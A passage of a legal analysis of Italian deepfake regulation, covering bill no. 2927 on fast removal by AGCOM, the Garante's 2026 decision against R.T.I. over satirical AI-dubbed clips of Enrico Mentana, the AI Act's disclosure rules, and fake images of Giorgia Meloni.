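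She therefore has several ways to hold him responsible and some chance of limiting the picture's spread, but no authority can guarantee that every copy will be deleted.

### The bill for faster removal

On 11 May 2026 Anna Ascani, Elly Schlein and other members of the opposition Democratic Party presented bill no. 2927 to the Chamber of Deputies. They argue that Italy has no urgent administrative procedure designed for deepfakes. Victims of sexual deepfakes have to rely on Article 144-bis, and victims of other kinds have nothing comparable. The Garante can act only where someone has broken data protection law, and it has no general power to set deadlines for platforms. The DSA requires platforms to handle reports without undue delay but sets no time limit, and others can save a picture and upload it elsewhere within a few hours.

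Under the bill, anyone who finds an unlawful deepfake could send the platform a removal request, with a copy to AGCOM, the communications regulator. The platform would have two hours to remove a sexual or nude deepfake of an identifiable person and 24 hours to remove any other unlawful deepfake. If it did nothing, AGCOM could order removal without first hearing the other side, and the platform would have 30 minutes to comply. For serious or repeated violations, AGCOM could have internet providers block access to the content. The 48-hour procedure before the Garante would remain available.

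The bill appears to be pending in the Chamber. It comes from the opposition, so it needs votes from the government's majority to pass.

Its sponsors chose AGCOM because it is already Italy's coordinator under the DSA and has long experience ordering removals and blocks. The choice also suits the problem, because how fast a platform takes down a picture concerns the platform's conduct, and judging that should not require a finding on who controlled which data. AGCOM could also make a site unreachable from Italy, which the Garante could not do with Clothoff.

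The main argument against AGCOM is that victims already know the Garante, which handles hundreds of reports about intimate images a year and has staff used to dealing with frightened people. With two authorities, a woman with a fake nude online would have to work out whether to use the two-hour procedure, the 48-hour one or both. The Garante may also want the job. Beeble's *The Digital Kill Switch* (2026), a company blog post, says the Garante is seeking the power to block deepfake platforms itself, but this is weak evidence.

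On balance, AGCOM is the better choice for removal and blocking, provided victims can file one report that reaches both authorities. The bill requires the Garante to pass on violations it discovers but does not create a shared form. The bill also provides no new public money, apart from a share of the fines for AGCOM, even though checking two-hour deadlines at night and on weekends would take staff.

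Two other weaknesses would remain whichever authority Parliament chose. Many large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a member state may not impose general obligations on platforms established in another one. Google, Meta and TikTok had brought that case over an Austrian law. An order to remove a particular picture is therefore easier to defend than a two-hour rule for all platforms. The bill also relies on web addresses or other technical identifiers to locate the content, which works for a public post but would do little for the colleague whose picture is circulating in a private chat.

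## When is a deepfake of a public figure unlawful?

Italian law gives well-known people less control over their image than everyone else. Under the copyright law of 1941, anyone may publish a portrait without consent if the subject's fame or public office justifies it, but not if publication would harm the subject's honour, reputation or dignity. A deepfake complicates this rule because it shows something that never happened. The Garante's board addressed this problem in decision no. 577 of 23 July 2026, when it forbade a broadcaster to keep using satirical deepfakes of the news anchor Enrico Mentana.

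### The clips

Mentana is the director of the evening news on La7. *Striscia la Notizia* is a satirical programme on a competing channel, Canale 5, and is published by R.T.I., a Mediaset group company. According to the digital marketing news site PPC Land (2026), the programme took real footage of Mentana in his studio, with the La7 news logo in view, and used AI to dub him with lines by its own writers that referred to real news events. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Data Protection Authority* reports instead that the programme digitally inserted his image into the studio. The first version is more likely, since it matches R.T.I.'s account and the board's findings.

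R.T.I. also put the segments on the programme's website, its social media channels and the streaming platform Mediaset Infinity. Mentana sent a cease-and-desist letter, and R.T.I.'s lawyers replied that the clips were parody. He then complained to the Garante.

He said many people had believed the clips, and cited comments under the programme's posts that called him stupid, ignorant, drunk, a clown and a coward. These comments are weaker evidence than he suggested, because people also insult the target of a joke they have understood. He also said that many users had asked him to explain remarks he appeared to have made. That is better evidence, because people don't generally ask for an explanation of remarks they know are a joke, but he seems not to have said how many users asked.

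### The broadcaster's defences and Mentana's replies

R.T.I.'s main defence was satire. It relied on a 2024 order of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, under which satire need not be true because it expresses an ironic judgment through implausibility and hyperbole. It also relied on Article 85 of the GDPR, which lets national law exempt journalism and artistic expression from many of the regulation's rules. R.T.I. argued that satirists therefore need neither consent nor any other legal basis under Article 6, and that someone as prominent as Mentana should expect them to use his data. The programme had made satirical deepfakes since 2019, and R.T.I. said that none of the other public figures in them had complained.

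Mentana answered that satire has to start from a news event in which its target is the protagonist, but that the programme had used him in his professional role to present invented news and opinions he does not hold, which made him its mouthpiece rather than its target. Mentana's definition is too narrow. Menghini (2022), in *Libertà di satira, una sfida per i social media*, adopts a broader one: satire is basically the deliberate use of humour for aggressive purposes, often against a powerful politician and in the context of current events. A fake newscast that mocks the government through a newsreader would fit that description.

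R.T.I. also argued that it had paid for the footage, and that La7 had licensed it under a March 2021 contract, received regular reports on its use and never objected. At a hearing in February 2026, the company stressed that it had bought the images rather than scraped them from the web. Mentana replied that R.T.I. had not produced the contract, and that broadcasters routinely license extracts to one another. He said such a licence lets the buyer show the footage, but La7 could not authorise anyone to alter it in ways that harm the people in it.

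Another argument was that the clips were ordinary impersonation, with software replacing a human voice actor. Mentana pointed out that an impersonator reproduces a person's characteristic traits without taking recordings of that person and distorting them. His distinction is less clear in data protection law, because a sketch about an identifiable journalist is arguably information about him too. But it is convincing as a description of what the audience sees. Viewers can usually tell that an impersonator is somebody else, whereas real footage of Mentana at his own desk gives them a reason to believe the words.

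The two sides also disagreed about the notices. R.T.I. said that it had disclosed the use of AI from the first broadcast, put an explanation under each video on its website, and added a note in the title and a scrolling caption on Mediaset Infinity. It claimed that it could have left these out because the speaker was obviously not the real Mentana. Mentana replied that a notice on a website helps only attentive viewers and does not help someone who starts watching halfway through a segment. He said that most of the extracts on social media had not mentioned AI before his letter, and that R.T.I. would have had no reason to add notices afterwards if the fakes had been as crude as it maintained. He also doubted that most people know the word "deepfake".

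Finally, R.T.I. noted that the AI Act does not prohibit deepfakes as such, and that its duty to disclose them is lighter for satirical works and would not apply until 2 August 2026. Mentana does not seem to have answered this point, but he had little need to because his complaint rested on the GDPR.

### What the board decided

The board agreed with R.T.I. that the clips were an exercise of freedom of expression. Articles 136 to 139 of Italy's privacy code therefore applied, which allow personal data to be used for this purpose without consent as long as the use respects the rights, fundamental freedoms and dignity of the people concerned. This made La7's licence largely irrelevant. R.T.I. did not need it as a substitute for Mentana's consent, because satire requires none, and it could not excuse how R.T.I. had used his image.

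The board found fault with that use. The clips showed the real Mentana in the studio where he works, and the dubbing was hard to notice. The invented statements seemed truthful at first sight and were not exaggerated enough to be obviously fake. In the board's view, the genuine professional setting made the processing particularly insidious for his personal identity and risked turning him into a vehicle of disinformation. The board took the mocking and offensive messages he had received as confirmation of that risk.

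The board held that the notices did not fix this, because they were not clear enough for the technological knowledge of "an average or in any case inattentive public". It said R.T.I. should have made them more explicit and repeated them at various points in the broadcast to reach less attentive viewers and those who tuned in late.

The board found a breach of Article 5, on lawfulness, fairness and transparency. It also found a breach of Article 25, because R.T.I. had not planned for the harm the clips might do to him. When the Garante's office opened the proceedings, it had also alleged breaches of Article 6, of the GDPR's rules on purpose and data minimisation, and of Article 137 of the privacy code, but the board's findings include none of these. The board therefore objected to how R.T.I. made and presented the clips, not to a satirist's right to use a public figure's image.

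R.T.I. may no longer process Mentana's data in this way, although it may keep the clips for possible court proceedings. If it breaks this ban, it risks criminal penalties as well as a fine. The board also issued a reprimand, which some English accounts call a "warning", and gave the company thirty days to explain how it had complied. The board imposed no fine because the legal question was new, the technology was recent and its limits were still unsettled, especially in entertainment. That was lenient, given that the programme had seven years' experience with the technique. The Garante published the decision on 7 August 2026, so other broadcasters will find it harder to argue that the issue is new.

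### Did R.T.I. appeal?

No appeal seems to have been reported as of early December 2026. R.T.I. had thirty days from notification to appeal, so the deadline has almost certainly passed, even allowing for the Italian courts' August break. An appeal filed in time could still be pending but unreported.

R.T.I. would have had some chance of success. On 22 January 2026 the Court of Rome overturned the Garante's sanction against the public broadcaster RAI, according to Legance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority has mandatory time limits for exercising its* (2026). RAI's investigative programme *Report* had aired a private conversation between the then culture minister and his wife. The court examined the balance between data protection and press freedom, and held that the Garante's time limits for imposing sanctions are mandatory.

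R.T.I. could have argued that the Garante acted too late and that free expression protected the clips. The Garante's office opened formal proceedings almost six months after its first request for information in March 2025, and the board decided ten months later. Whether this was too slow depends on when the time limits began to run. R.T.I.'s free expression argument would have been weaker than RAI's. RAI had broadcast an authentic recording and argued that the public needed to hear the tone of the conversation, whereas Mentana never spoke the words in the clips.

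### Does the standard burden satire?

The GDPR protects the person shown and benefits viewers only indirectly. The board's test still depends largely on what viewers understand, because a viewer who believes the clip gets a false idea of what Mentana thinks. If *Striscia* had invented a newsreader who resembled nobody, the clips could have misled just as many people, but the Garante would have had no case.

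The ruling on satire that R.T.I. cited also supports the board's position more than R.T.I.'s. The Court of Cassation exempted satire from having to be true because its implausibility and hyperbole let the audience recognise it as satire. That reasoning applies much less to a clip that sounds like the real news. A satirist can therefore stay within the law either by exaggerating so much that nobody could take the clip seriously or by labelling it clearly throughout.

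Some satire depends on viewers realising for themselves that it is a joke, and a permanent caption spoils that. Human impersonators do not have to display one. But the drawback is modest, and a caption built into the picture stays with the clip when people share extracts on social media, where Mentana said most of the notices had been missing. It was reasonable to require one in his case because a newsreader's work depends on viewers being able to trust what they see him say in his own studio. The case for a caption is weaker when a deepfake shows something plainly impossible, such as a prime minister singing opera on the moon.

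The decision is less satisfactory on how clear a notice has to be. An average viewer differs from an inattentive one, and EU consumer law, for comparison, assumes an average consumer who is reasonably observant. A workable reading is that the notice must reach an ordinary viewer who joins late or is only half watching. PPC Land reads the decision more strictly, as requiring notices that reach the least attentive member of the audience, but no caption could do that because someone will always be looking away. The board could have settled the matter by saying what would be enough, such as a legible caption on screen for the whole clip. The ban covers only processing "in the manner described", so R.T.I. could arguably air a properly labelled version, but a cautious broadcaster may prefer to give up the technique.

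The board's test also leaves out the maker's intention. *Deepfake al voto l'Italia ha un'opportunità di leadership europea*, an opinion piece by Creatori di Futuro about fake videos in election campaigns, proposes letting AGCOM order the removal, within 24 hours, only of content made to deceive voters, and not of satire or declared parody. The *Striscia* clips would probably stay up under such a rule. Requiring an intent to deceive is sensible for fast removal before an election, when a mistake could silence legitimate criticism. It is less suitable for a data protection case, because the harm to Mentana was the same whether or not the writers meant to fool anyone.

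### The AI Act's lighter rule for satire

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes two duties. Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it. Those who use such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The second duty has applied since 2 August 2026, ten days after the Mentana decision. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

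If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the user must still disclose it, but only in a way that does not hamper the audience's enjoyment of the work. Advertising does not qualify for this lighter requirement. The European Commission published guidelines on these rules on 20 July 2026.

PPC Land thinks *Striscia* would clearly qualify. That is right for the programme as a whole, which viewers would not mistake for a newscast. It is less certain for a short social media clip that shows only Mentana at his desk, because viewers may see nothing clearly satirical in it.

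The AI Act may also be less lenient than R.T.I. assumed. Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and to reach people at the latest when they are first exposed to the content. Someone who tunes in halfway through is first exposed in the middle of the clip, so a single announcement at the start might not satisfy either law. A small caption that stays on screen would probably satisfy both without ruining the joke.

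Someone who properly labels a deepfake complies with Article 50 of the AI Act, even if the content humiliates the person in it. But the Garante can still examine whether the processing was fair and respected that person's dignity under the GDPR and the privacy code.

The Garante has treated the AI Act's disclosure rules differently in its two main cases. In the Clothoff order, it objected to a faint "Fake" mark. The European Audiovisual Observatory points out that the Garante also referred there to Recitals 133 and 134, the parts of the AI Act's preamble that explain Article 50. In the Mentana case, it decided on the GDPR alone. This was safer because R.T.I. was correct that Article 50's disclosure duty did not yet apply, and the Garante does not enforce that article.

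### The fake pictures of Giorgia Meloni

On 5 May 2026 the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wrote on social media that political opponents were passing off several AI-generated photographs of her as real, according to Arab News' *Italy’s Meloni warns over AI deepfakes after false photos circulate* (2026). She republished one that showed her sitting on a bed in her underwear. The original post of the image had called it shameful and unworthy of her office, Denník Štandard's *Meloni calls out deepfakes after fake images surface* reported. Meloni joked that its creator had improved her looks, but warned that deepfakes can harm anyone and that many victims are less able to defend themselves than she is.

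The Garante does not seem to have taken any action of its own over these pictures or commented on them. It spoke about such cases only in general terms. MLex's *Deepfake tech providers must comply with GDPR, Italian watchdog says* (2026) reports that the Garante's annual report, published on 2 July 2026, named women, minors and public figures as the main victims of deepfakes. The annual report covers 2025, so this was not a response to her post.

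The Garante could probably have acted on a complaint or on its own initiative. Someone who publishes such a picture on an open profile cannot claim that doing so is a household activity. Satire would not be a good defence either, because a realistic photograph that its publisher presents as genuine and then condemns contains no exaggeration for the audience to recognise. Publishing it would be unfair and opaque processing under the reasoning the board adopted two months later for Mentana.

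The answer is less clear if the publisher had labelled the picture as fake and called it satire. Cartoonists have drawn politicians naked for centuries, and the Mentana decision offers little guidance because it was based mainly on deception. The privacy code's condition about dignity should decide the matter. Unlike a caricature, a realistic sexual image gives viewers the impression of seeing the woman's own body, and a satirist can criticise a prime minister's decisions without such an image. Meloni's own use of the picture is different because she chose to show it.

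She could also use the GDPR's right to erasure to make platforms remove the picture, as Euronews' *Meloni's AI warning highlights Europe’s fight against ‘nudification’ apps* advised victims of fake content to do after her post. That right has an exception for freedom of expression, which a platform might invoke for a picture of a politician, but the argument would be very unlikely to succeed for this one. The EU's ban on nudify apps did not yet apply in May. Even now it might not cover a tool that made this picture, because it concerns images of intimate parts or sexual activity, and Meloni appeared in underwear.

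### The case over pornographic fakes

Meloni had already gone to court over pornographic deepfakes of herself. *Meloni posts AI generated nude to warn of deepfake danger*, an unsigned online article, describes a 2024 case against two men accused of making the deepfakes and posting them on adult websites. The case is before a criminal court in Sassari, Sardinia, where she asked for €100,000 in damages. Denník Štandard's May 2026 article describes it as a defamation suit and mentions no verdict.

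The charge was defamation because the specific offence of spreading harmful deepfakes dates only from October 2025, and criminal law does not apply retroactively.

There is also no record of the Garante acting in this case. Once prosecutors had identified the men, it could have added little beyond ordering the men to delete the videos and stop using her image, since it cannot send anyone to prison or award damages.

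### Performers and advertising

The same rules protect actors and singers from sexual fakes, and the Garante's warning of December 2025 expressly covered the voices and images of famous people. Unlike most politicians, performers also risk having companies use their faces or voices to sell things. An advertiser that clones a singer's voice cannot rely on the provisions that allowed *Striscia* to proceed without consent. It needs a legal basis under Article 6, which in practice will nearly always be the singer's agreement. A licence from the recordings' owner would not be enough, for the reason Mentana gave about La7's footage.
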